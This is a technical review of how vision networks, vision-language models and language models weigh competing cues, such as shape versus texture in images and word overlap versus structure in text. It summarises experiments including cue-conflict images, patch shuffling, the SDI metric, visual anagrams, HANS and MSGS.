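Most of the chatbots, though not GPT-4V, chose the shape more often than the texture, but none did so nearly as often as people. GPT-4V refused to answer about 10% of the time. Language may have contributed to the higher scores, but the CLIP results show that the encoder's architecture and the last data it was trained on also made a large difference. With a ResNet-50 encoder, CLIP followed texture at least as strongly as the ImageNet network, even though it was trained on captions. With a vision transformer, it followed shape until fine-tuning on ImageNet cut its shape bias nearly in half. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) does report a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of image classifiers, on conflict images made from a small version of ImageNet.

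The language model also changes the shape bias. The chatbots' shape biases ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above those of their own encoders. The three models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect put nearly all their confidence in a single answer. The second most likely answer was usually not the other cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The language model had in effect dropped one of the cues, although the encoder had passed on information about both.

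An all-or-nothing choice may be unavoidable when the options are "cat" and "elephant", because no answer lies halfway between them. Psychologists who study perception often avoid this by asking for a quantity instead of a category and making the two cues disagree only slightly. If a picture indicates 0.50, a sentence indicates 0.60 and the answer is 0.53, the picture has a weight of 0.7. An ideal observer would weight each cue by its reliability, 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of the errors made with that cue alone. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies this method to pictures and text. In all six models, the picture's weight rose when the ideal weight did. The method can't be applied directly to the cat and the elephant, so conflict images of that kind show which cue determines the answer but little about whether that is reasonable given how reliable each cue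 is.

### Changing the preference with a prompt

These models take instructions, so a user can ask them to use one cue. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question, "Which option best describes the image?", with a request to identify the primary shape or the primary texture. They also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, giving it the shape bias and accuracy that each one produced. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little loss of accuracy. The neutral question gave 68%, so most of the movement was towards texture. The search used the test images, so the range may be narrower on other images.

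Altering the image had a much stronger effect than altering the words. Adding noise to the image raised the same model's shape bias to 91.7%, and shuffling squares of the image lowered it to 6.1%. People are similarly hard to redirect. Their shape bias was still about 70% in the control experiment, down from 96%.

Changing the prompt does not necessarily change how a model processes the picture. A model that answers "elephant" when asked about the texture of a cat covered in elephant skin is correctly following the instruction. The experiment shows that a model often retains enough information about the cue it would otherwise ignore for an instruction to recover it. Shape bias therefore depends on the question as well as the model. Small changes of wording, such as asking for "the object in the image", changed LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias by no more than one point, so the scores under neutral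 prompts are at least stable.

The chatbots in that study date from 2023 and early 2024. Tür and colleagues gave somewhat newer ones, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, the same naming task as their human participants. Like the people, the models accepted changes of texture more readily than changes of shape. But they applied the new name too often overall, extending it to altered objects that people rejected. The pictures came from image generators, and when the researchers checked 100 of the more complex edits by hand, they found 18 faulty, so small differences between kinds of change mean little.

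A model can also favour shape while being poor at recognising it. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested leading models on shapes and textures taken from real photographs and placed in synthetic scenes. The models performed well below people on both, and did much better with shapes of familiar objects than with abstract ones. All 16 shapes in the standard conflict test belong to familiar objects, so a model can score well by recognising a cat, for example, even if it cannot match an outline it has no name for.

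## Suppressing or isolating one cue at a time

Conflict tests measure preference. To measure how much a network relies on texture, an experimenter can take ordinary photographs, remove the texture, leave the rest as intact as possible and count how many objects the network can still name. The result is usually a ratio:

retained accuracy = accuracy without the cue / accuracy on the original pictures

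A network that correctly classifies 95% of the originals and 76% of the smoothed copies retains 80% of its accuracy. A larger loss suggests greater reliance on the missing cue, provided that the operation removes little else and that the network isn't failing just because the altered images are unfamiliar. A small loss may only mean that the network used another cue instead. Ranking two cues also requires removing about as much of one as of the other, and most of the current dispute is about that requirement.

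### Removing cues from photographs

Burgert and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. They made four altered copies of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid of squares and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
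- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. Fur becomes a flat patch, but the edge between the cat and the wall stays fairly sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw only one version of any picture, for 200 milliseconds, and then clicked one of 16 category names or a button marked "not clear". The networks classified the same pictures. The table shows retained accuracy.

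| System | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
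| CLIP with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Moving the small squares reduced performance most for every system, including people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Architecture alone doesn't determine how heavily a network depends on local shape. A newer training recipe raised the performance retained by the same ResNet-50 from 28% to 62%, but EfficientNet, which also had newer training, retained only 24%.

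A network's answer counted only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50 scored 36% without local shape and 84% without texture, so the order stayed the same. Shuffling hurt recognition more than smoothing did for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The labels least affected by shuffling included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which have repetitive patterns. When the researchers suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

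### What else shuffling changes

Shuffling also adds straight seams that photographs don't contain. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from shuffled pictures onto the unshuffled originals. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the seams alone and 7% after real shuffling, while ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% and 35%. Seams therefore can't explain the whole loss, but on their own they reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly half. They also interrupt some contours, so the drop isn't purely a response to unfamiliar lines. With a 4 × 4 grid, the ResNet-50 scored 81% with the seams alone. The control did not include the 6 × 6 grid used in the main experiment.

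Newer training recipes often erase rectangles from pictures or paste in pieces of other pictures, so some networks may have already learned to handle seams. But this probably doesn't explain most of the ResNet-50's improvement. With the 8 × 8 grid, newer training raised its score from 7% to 34% on shuffled pictures, but only from 54% to 55% on the control pictures, which had seams but no shuffling. Training on incomplete objects could still have helped.

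Shuffling also damages texture. The largest BagNet uses windows 33 pixels wide. A window of that size fits inside a 37-pixel square in only 5 × 5 of 37 × 37 possible positions, or about 2%, and crosses a seam in the rest. Even a network that recognised fur from such windows and ignored shape entirely would therefore lose most of its intact windows. For windows 9 pixels wide, 61% of positions fit inside a square. The researchers' own checks could not detect this damage because their two texture measures record only how much fine detail a picture contains.

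The same checks show that the experiment suppressed shape much more than texture. At nearly the settings used in the experiment, the bilateral filter left 52% of the measured texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the measured shape.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Comparing the effect of one operation on different kinds of image avoids part of this problem. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite images. Because the collections had different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the originals as 1:

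relative accuracy = (*A*<sub>altered</sub> − *A*<sub>chance</sub>) / (*A*<sub>original</sub> − *A*<sub>chance</sub>)

On photographs, shuffling did by far the most damage, and smoothing or greyscale did little. Except on chest X-rays, which are already grey, the medical networks depended more on colour, which carries diagnostic information in stained tissue and pictures of skin. The satellite networks lost a good deal from greyscale but the most from smoothing, which makes sense because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. Smoothing may also remove more useful information from satellite images simply because their informative detail is finer.

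Earlier training also affected the results. Satellite networks that started from ImageNet weights lost up to 20% less performance than networks trained from scratch when texture or colour was removed, and up to 7% more when images were shuffled. These results are consistent with the cropping and relabelling experiments on ImageNet, in which changing the training data shifted cue preference within a single architecture.

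### Matching the amount of damage

Jiang and colleagues object that an accuracy drop depends both on how much a network relies on a cue and on how much category information the operation destroyed. Even a network that used shape and texture equally would seem to rely more on shape if the experimenter removed more shape information than texture information. Scoring how well edges and fine detail are preserved doesn't solve this, because those scores don't measure category information. For example, moving a photograph of a cat sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its scores for preserved shape, although the cat is as recognisable as before.

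Their alternative is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder it has become to separate the 16 categories. The calculation uses simple measurements instead of a trained network's features:

1. Describe each picture with wavelets, which record how much detail of each size and orientation there is at each position. Do this for the whole picture, its quarters and its sixteenths.
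2. Compress the description to at most 512 numbers. Then, using only the unaltered pictures, find up to 15 combinations of these numbers that best separate the categories.
3. Calculate the same combinations for the altered pictures. Divide the scatter between categories, *S<sub>B</sub>*, by the scatter within them, *S<sub>W</sub>*, to get a separability ratio *J*.
4. Compare this ratio with the one for the unaltered pictures:

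SDI = 1 − *J*<sub>altered</sub> / *J*<sub>original</sub>

If the ratio is 4 for the original pictures and 3 after blurring, the SDI is 0.25. A shape distortion that also lowers the ratio to 3 counts as equally damaging, and the experimenter can compare a network's accuracy with each change.

The researchers used Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour, to suppress texture. To suppress shape, they used grid distortion, which bends the picture by moving a grid of points in different directions. They varied the strength of both, plotted each network's retained accuracy against the SDI, and compared the two curves where they overlapped. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, which reverses the earlier result.

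### Whether the matching caused the reversal

Their pilot results suggest that it mostly did not. Here is what the same five CNNs retained at one fixed strength of each operation, before any matching.

| CNN | Retained under blur | Retained under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |
| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |

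Before matching, four of the five models lost more from blur. Matching reversed the order only for EfficientNet, so most of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues probably comes from the change of operations.

Changing the texture operation seems to matter less than changing the shape operation. Burgert and colleagues had repeated their comparison of image types with Gaussian blur and with squares rotated in place, and found much the same patterns. But one ResNet-50 retains 72% under distortion, while another retains only 28% after shuffling. Comparing the 64% for blur with that 28% again suggests that local shape matters more than texture, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different trained networks and scoring rules.

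Distortion and shuffling also remove different aspects of shape. Bending a picture keeps neighbouring points together, so an ear may be stretched but stays in one piece. Shuffling can cut the ear in two and put the halves in opposite corners. A CNN could therefore tolerate bent outlines quite well and still depend on intact local parts, in which case both teams' measurements would be right. Blur adds to the ambiguity because it softens fine contours along with texture. Jiang and colleagues' blurred pictures scored 0.57 on gradient correlation, their measure of contour preservation, on which an unaltered picture scores 1.

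The reference features could also bias the result towards texture. The wavelet description records where each piece of detail lies, so bending a picture can raise the SDI even if a CNN, which tolerates small shifts, still recognises every part. Matching would then pair a distortion that is mild for the network with a blur that is severe for it, and the network would seem to rely on texture. The five-pixel shift exposes the same weakness in the older measures.

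The researchers also used the same 800 pictures to choose the combinations that separate the categories and to calculate the baseline ratio. With 512 numbers per picture, category would seem to account for about 64% of the variance along the chosen combinations, on average, even if the numbers were random, but for none of it in new pictures. Some of the SDI may therefore reflect any departure from those 800 pictures rather than a loss of category information. It isn't clear which operation this would favour.

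Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the formula, but it is weaker evidence that the result doesn't depend on the wavelet features. They limit their conclusion to the operations, networks, pictures and features they used. Calibrating patch shuffling on the same index would help, as would repeating the matching with reference features that ignore small shifts.

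Their comparison of CNNs with vision transformers is more reliable, because both kinds of network received identical pictures. At the fixed strengths, five transformers retained 84% on average under either blur or distortion, while the CNNs retained 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. Across the full range of strengths, the transformers had a clear advantage at most levels of blur, but under distortion they had one mainly when the damage was severe.

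The same difference appeared in their brain-encoding test. With the encoding models held fixed, blurring or distorting the photographs worsened predictions of visual cortex responses for both kinds of network, but less for the transformers. The participants had seen only the original photographs, so this result shows how stable the networks' features are but doesn't show which cue the brain uses.

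### The same parts in a new arrangement

A network may fail on a shuffled version of an ordinary photograph simply because shuffling turns the object into a jumble. The wolf-and-elephant test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, by Fenil Doshi and colleagues, avoids this problem because both arrangements of the squares show a recognisable animal.

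The researchers made these pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt. At each step, the model estimated the noise in the first arrangement of the squares using one prompt, and in the second arrangement using another. The researchers' program moved the squares of the second estimate back to their original places and combined the two estimates, so the picture gradually came to fit one prompt in each arrangement.

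The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network must name both animals in a pair, so random guessing would be correct about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9).

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer, trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP transformer, trained with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
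| DINOv2 transformer, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, while the best models came close to the human score. The two transformers with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy differed by 54 points, which is direct evidence that models with similar accuracy on natural photographs can differ greatly in their use of global shape. However, the scoring rule exaggerates such gaps. If a network's successes on the two pictures were independent, a score of 16.7% would correspond to naming 41% of individual pictures correctly, and 77.8% would correspond to 88%.

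A network might still find local clues where two squares meet, since those borders differ between the arrangements. The BagNets, which see only small patches, control for this, and their low scores suggest that such clues are of little use. The researchers also cropped 16 pixels from each side of the picture, which trims the outer squares, and these differ between arrangements. The BagNets' low scores help with this smaller flaw too.

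Doshi and colleagues also tested the mechanism in DINOv2 by restricting which image patches could exchange information, one layer at a time. When each patch could exchange information only with patches up to two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply, most of all when the restriction was in the middle layers. When they blocked nearby patches and allowed only distant ones, the score hardly changed. The low-scoring, label-trained transformer depended less on distant patches. In ResNet-50's final layer, the representations of a wolf and an elephant made from the same squares were still more alike than those of two wolves made from different squares. In EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring model, the two wolves' representations were more alike.

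The pictures are imitation paintings on grey backgrounds, so unfamiliarity could lower some networks' scores. Across the 86 models, robustness to noise correlated with the anagram score at 0.81 and with shape bias at 0.62. Doshi and colleagues see this as a benefit of processing whole shapes, but a network that handles unfamiliar pictures well in general would also do well on both tests. Testing the networks on single-animal paintings from the same generator, made without the anagram constraint, would help separate the two explanations.

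### Presenting one cue alone

Another approach is to split each photograph into two pictures, one keeping mostly shape and the other mostly texture, and test the network on both. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) did this for 43 classifiers in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. To make the shape picture, they let colours spread along edges but hardly across them until the surfaces were flat in colour. To make the texture picture, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same photograph.

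A ResNet-101 named 33% of the shape pictures and 85% of the texture pictures. CLIP with a vision transformer named 80% and 76%. To turn such pairs into one number, the researchers divided each accuracy by its average over all the networks:

shape score = (*Q<sub>S</sub>*/*s*) / (*Q<sub>S</sub>*/*s* + *Q<sub>T</sub>*/*t*)

*Q<sub>S</sub>* and *Q<sub>T</sub>* are a network's accuracies on shape and texture pictures, and *s* and *t* are the average accuracies across the 43 networks. A score of 0.5 means that a network's balance between shape and texture is typical of those networks, although Heinert and colleagues treat a score above 0.5 as a bias towards shape. A large ConvNeXt correctly classified 84% of the shape pictures and 97% of the texture pictures, yet its score was 0.56, because average accuracy was much lower on the shape pictures.

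The shape score and the conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues ranked the networks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.905. The agreement depended on how the researchers made the texture pictures. With ordinary square patches the correlation was 0.268, and with diamond-shaped patches it was −0.296. Because the researchers also used this correlation to compare the candidate methods, the high value does not independently confirm either test.

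The texture pictures show how much the cue labels depend on the experimenter. Their 32 cells are about the same size as the 36 squares used by Burgert and colleagues. One team treats rearranged fragments as texture, and counts success on them as evidence that a network uses texture. The other treats them as pictures without local shape, and counts failure on them as evidence that a network relies on local shape. A fragment that contains both fur and an ear can support either description. The networks and scoring rules also differ, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

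A network's average accuracy on the two kinds of picture, relative to its accuracy on the originals, had a rank correlation of 0.951 with its robustness to noise, blur and other corruptions. The correlation for shape bias, measured by the conflict test, was 0.793. For image classifiers, being able to use either cue when the other is missing seems to matter more for robustness than preferring shape.

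Vision-language models can be tested on shape recognition without having to name the shape. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sagi Eppel and colleagues showed models four panels and asked which of the last three contained the same shape as the first, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Many of the shapes resemble no familiar object because a program cut them out of photographs by colour or brightness. The researchers then changed the shapes' rotation, colour and texture, with 500 pictures for each test.

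OpenAI's o4-mini matched 99% of these shapes when only the colours varied and 96% when the shapes were also rotated. When varied textures replaced the plain colours, it matched 94% without rotation and 83% with rotation. People scored 100% every time. o4-mini matched 92% of outlines of familiar objects when both texture and rotation varied. Texture carries no information about the right answer here, so the errors come more from texture interference and a limited ability to compare shapes than from reliance on a useful cue. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so current ones may well do better.

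In the texture tests, GPT-4o matched 91% of materials across different three-dimensional objects, close to the human score of 93%. On flat textures, which people found easier, it scored 88% and people scored 98%. Eppel and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on more realistic scenes than abstract patterns.

They also tested whether the models extract more information about a shape than their verbal descriptions contain. Gemini 1.5 Pro described each panel separately, and a second model chose an answer from the descriptions alone. This method scored 68% on rotated, textured shapes, compared with 58% when Gemini answered from the picture. The researchers conclude that the models represent shapes largely through verbal concepts. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but similar scores don't prove that both methods use the same information.

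The anagram results can be compared with a test of DINOv2 on unfamiliar shapes. When Eppel and colleagues matched rotated, textured shapes by the similarity of their DINOv2 features, accuracy was 35%, close to chance. A small network trained to extract shape from those features reached 63%. "Uses shape" can therefore refer to two abilities that evidently don't always occur together. A model of the same family can be among the best at recognising an animal from the arrangement of its parts and still fail to treat two copies of an unfamiliar outline as alike.

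*BareBones* (2026) reduces pictures to pure silhouettes, so a vision-language model cannot use texture, lighting or context. Silhouettes isolate the outline better than smoothed photographs do, but if a model fails on them, the cause may be domain shift.

### Preferring texture while depending on local shape

A network can classify conflict images by texture and still need local shape to recognise ordinary photographs. This could happen if the two cues cover different amounts of the picture. For example, a network might divide a picture into 36 squares and add up the evidence for each animal. A recognisable part, such as an ear, adds 2 units, and a square of fur or skin adds 0.4. The network names the animal with the most evidence if the total is above 5.

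In an ordinary photograph, a cat shows three clear parts and its fur fills ten squares. The parts give "cat" 6 units and the fur gives it 4, for a total of 10. If we smooth away the fur, 6 units remain and the network still answers correctly. It fails when we break up the parts, which leaves only 4 units, so by the test of reliance it depends on local shape.

Now an experimenter covers the whole picture with elephant skin. The cat's parts still contribute 6 units to "cat", but the 36 squares of skin contribute 14.4 to "elephant", so the network answers "elephant". If the skin covered only the cat's ten squares, "elephant" would get 4 units and the network would answer "cat". Tartaglini and colleagues found a similar shift toward shape in real networks when they faded the texture behind the object. Small shapes within the transferred texture, such as whole bottles, could also add to the texture's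 apparent influence.

The suppression results therefore don't refute the conflict results. The title of the paper by Burgert and colleagues denies that CNNs are biased towards texture, but their experiment measured reliance, and a ResNet-50 still follows texture in most conflicts. If local shape did turn out to matter most in ordinary photographs, the conflict results wouldn't be evidence against that finding. It helps to run both kinds of test on the same networks, as *The Shape of Events* does by combining conflict images, shape-only images and shuffled or rotated patches. The table compares the main designs, including the single-cue test that Kim and colleagues proposed as a replacement for conflict images.

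| Study | Operation | Question it can answer | Main finding | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Put one object's texture on another's shape | Which cue wins a conflict? | ResNet-50 usually follows texture, people shape | Texture fills the background and includes small shapes |
| Burgert and colleagues | Shuffle squares, smooth texture or remove colour | How much accuracy depends on each cue? | Basic ResNet-50 retains 28% without local shape, 80% with reduced texture | Seams, damaged texture and unequal strength |
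| Jiang and colleagues | Blur or bend pictures, matched by SDI | Which loss hurts more at similar damage? | All five CNNs lose more from blur | Blur softens contours; the SDI may overstate damage from bending |
| Doshi and colleagues | Rearrange the same squares into another animal | Can a network use the overall arrangement? | From near chance to near human level | Unfamiliar painted style |
| Heinert and colleagues | Make separate shape and texture pictures | How well does each cue work alone? | ResNet-101 names 33% by shape, 85% by texture | Result depends on the shuffling method |
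| Kim and colleagues | Show contours or texture patches from different categories | How sensitive is a network to each cue? | ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to both | Different objects test each cue |
| Eppel and colleagues | Match shapes or textures while other properties vary | Can a model recognise one cue despite changes in the rest? | o4-mini matches 83% of rotated, textured shapes, people 100% | Abstract, unfamiliar scenes; measures ability, not reliance |

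## Correlated cues in text

When one sentence follows logically from another, the two usually share many words. The first auxiliary verb in an English statement is usually the main one, so a rule based on word order and a rule based on grammatical structure often give the same result. Valid arguments tend to have believable conclusions, and longer answers are often better because they contain more information. In each case, a language model can do well on ordinary text by relying on either cue.

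Experimenters can put cues in conflict with less domain shift in text than in images. Swapping two nouns can reverse the meaning of a sentence and still leave ordinary English, while an image of a cat with elephant skin resembles nothing in a network's training data.

### The doctor and the actor

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and two hypotheses:

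- "The actor paid the doctor" follows from the premise.
- "The doctor paid the actor" does not.

The two hypotheses contain the same words, all of which are in the premise. A model that only checks for shared words must give both the same label and get one wrong. To get both right, a model has to recognize that "was paid by" reverses the usual order of payer and payee.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) suspected that models learn to rely on word overlap because it works on their training data. They searched MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs from crowdworkers, for pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in the other 261, so the overlap rule was right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in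 "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut based on negation, which leaves 128 pairs as evidence against the overlap rule.

They then built a test set called HANS, which covers the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. One treats any unbroken stretch of the premise as entailed, so it wrongly concludes from "The doctor near the actor danced" that "The actor danced". The other treats any complete clause in the premise as entailed, so it wrongly concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that "The artist slept". For each rule, the researchers wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so a model couldn't succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses such as "The book read the student".

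"Right for the Wrong Reasons" reports that four models trained on MNLI scored well on MNLI's own test but answered "entailment" almost every time on HANS. Their accuracy on HANS was nearly perfect where the word-overlap shortcut works and mostly below 10% where it fails, although guessing would get 50%. BERT correctly rejected entailment on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on 0% of pairs that swapped subject and object.

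BERT probably had the information it needed to avoid these failures, since other researchers had found that it does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the failures, which suggests that the original training data was a large part of the cause.

A recent rerun in *UNMASK* (2026) confirms that a model can score well on an ordinary test while relying on a shortcut. BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading. A method that searches for likely shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less raised accuracy on those pairs to 54.3% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point. But the HANS result had a standard deviation of 18.9 points across three training runs, so the improvement depended heavily on the random seed.

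Overlap is also hard to keep out of new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference test about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that guessing from overlap alone was 57% accurate on its unfiltered pairs, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three labels. Guessing from overlap was still 40% accurate on the hard version of the finished test.

### Two rules for making a question

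English speakers turn "The newts who don't fly do see my yak" into a question by moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front: "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" A learner who followed a simpler rule, to move the first auxiliary, would say "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" Both rules give the same result for sentences such as "The newts do see my yak". The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the rules, yet all learn the one based on sentence structure, so they must have an innate bias towards structure.

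McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks only on questions for which the rules agree, then tested them on sentences where the rules differ. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. The first word of each answer showed which rule a network had followed.

Details with no obvious connection to grammar changed the outcome. Networks built from a common unit called the LSTM moved the main auxiliary in 1–5% of test sentences (medians of 100 training runs). Networks built from a similar unit, the GRU, did so in 78% or 17%, depending on how they looked back at the input. Limiting the size of the numbers in an LSTM's memory raised the rate from 5% to 43%, perhaps because unlimited numbers make it easier to count word positions. For one design, the rate ranged from 17% to 90% depending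 only on the random seed and training order. Only networks that received the correct grammatical tree of each sentence consistently favoured structure, both in this task and in a second one about verb tense.

Later work found other conditions under which models learn the structural rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) points to the training objective as the reason earlier studies of transformers disagreed. Transformers trained only to produce the question from the statement did not learn the structural rule, but those trained to predict every word of both learned it after very long training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that the training data also matter. Sentences with one clause in the middle of another push models towards the structural rule, while training that leaves the rules in competition can produce different outcomes from different random seeds.

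### When pretraining changes the preference

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked how much text a language model must be trained on before it favours grammatical cues over superficial ones. Their test, MSGS, pairs four grammatical properties with five surface properties to make 20 classification tasks. In one task, the correct label depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing". In the training sentences, "the" appears in every positive example and no negative ones, so either cue gives a perfect score. In the test sentences, the two cues predict opposite labels, and the sentence patterns are ones the model did not see in training.

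The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels. It is 1 if the model always follows grammar and −1 if it always follows the surface cue. Before interpreting the score, the researchers checked that each model could learn each property when nothing else predicted the label. Otherwise, they could mistake a model's inability to learn one cue for a tendency to rely on the other.

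They trained three versions of the language model RoBERTa on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Most models passed most of the checks, even when trained on little text, though they needed about 100 million words to pass for two grammatical properties. Yet every model trained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface cue. Only the public RoBERTa favoured grammar fairly often, and it too often followed the surface cue.

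The researchers also replaced a few training examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to that rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. These results are better evidence for the effect of more pretraining text than the result for public RoBERTa, a single model from another team that was also pretrained on other kinds of text.

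As with the conflict images, a network can represent a feature without basing its answers on it. Among the surface cues, models readily used capital letters but seldom used sentence length, even when length predicted the label perfectly.

### Removing the nouns

Current language models usually receive instructions instead of training on each task, so they may not pick up a dataset's shortcuts the way models trained on it do. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight current models by deleting words that people need. Without its nouns, "The doctor was paid by the actor" becomes "The was paid by the". They measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained, as Burgert and colleagues did when they compared kinds of image.

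When nouns were removed, the seven models that answered directly and an older fine-tuned RoBERTa retained 36–72% on MNLI. They retained only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, was the exception, retaining 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but these figures come from only 400 items per task.

Text overlap with a public training corpus suggested that the models had not memorised MNLI, although it has been online for years. The premises of ANLI's first two rounds appeared in the corpus much more often (71–72%) than MNLI's (21%), and full-length hypotheses from either set were rare. The best evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some had hypotheses in MNLI's style, while others avoided its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When nouns were deleted, all eight models retained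 more accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the others. Deleting function words, such as "not", instead of nouns reversed this advantage. This reversal would not be expected if the MNLI-style items were merely easier.

Deleting words can bias a model toward one answer as well as remove information, which confounds the test. When nouns were deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items. Measured by raw accuracy, it retained only 22% of its above-chance performance, but correcting for the preferred answer raised this to 49%. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from the shift in how it answered rather than from lost information.

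Tests of deduction can contain overlap cues as well. In *JustLogic* (2025), a model reads a paragraph and judges whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. True and false statements always repeat a proposition from the paragraph, while uncertain ones come from elsewhere. A rule that used only this overlap scored 71.8%, more than GPT-4o's 65.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8%. On items where the rule could not help, GPT-4o scored 10.5 points below its overall accuracy and GPT-5.5 scored 5.6 points below. Part of each drop may be because those items are harder, but GPT-5.5 evidently depended less on the shortcut.

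Word overlap can still affect a model's internal features even after its answers improve. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that further training improved scores on standard measures of meaning but did not necessarily remove errors caused by shared words. Even models trained specifically to compare meanings struggled when two sentences shared most of their words but differed in a detail.

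### Whether every predictive word is an artefact

The word "not" predicts contradiction in MNLI, and "amazing" predicts a favourable film review. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that both correlations are artefacts in a test of language understanding. A competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse the effect of "amazing", so the word alone should say nothing about the label. With two labels, this requires

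*p*(*y* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) = 1/2

for every word *x<sub>i</sub>*. They call a task with this property a competency problem. They accept that someone who only wants to sort real film reviews should make use of "amazing". Their objection is to treating success with such words as evidence of understanding.

They also explain why such words are hard to avoid. Suppose an author starts from balanced examples but discards those that pair "amazing" with a negative label, with probability *r*, and draws again. The share of positive labels among the remaining examples with that word is

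1 / (2 − *r*)

which is 67% if the author discards half of them. Collecting more examples in the same way does not reduce this bias, and makes it easier to detect.

Their statistical test compares how often each word occurs with a label to the rate expected by chance. For SNLI, an inference dataset with three labels, they corrected for testing 28,000 words. By their formula, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artefact if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test therefore picks out common words such as "for" and "to", which earlier methods missed because their correlations are weak.

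These words also affected a trained model. When the input was a single word, the model gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most suspicious words than for the least suspicious. One-word inputs are very unlike the training data, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

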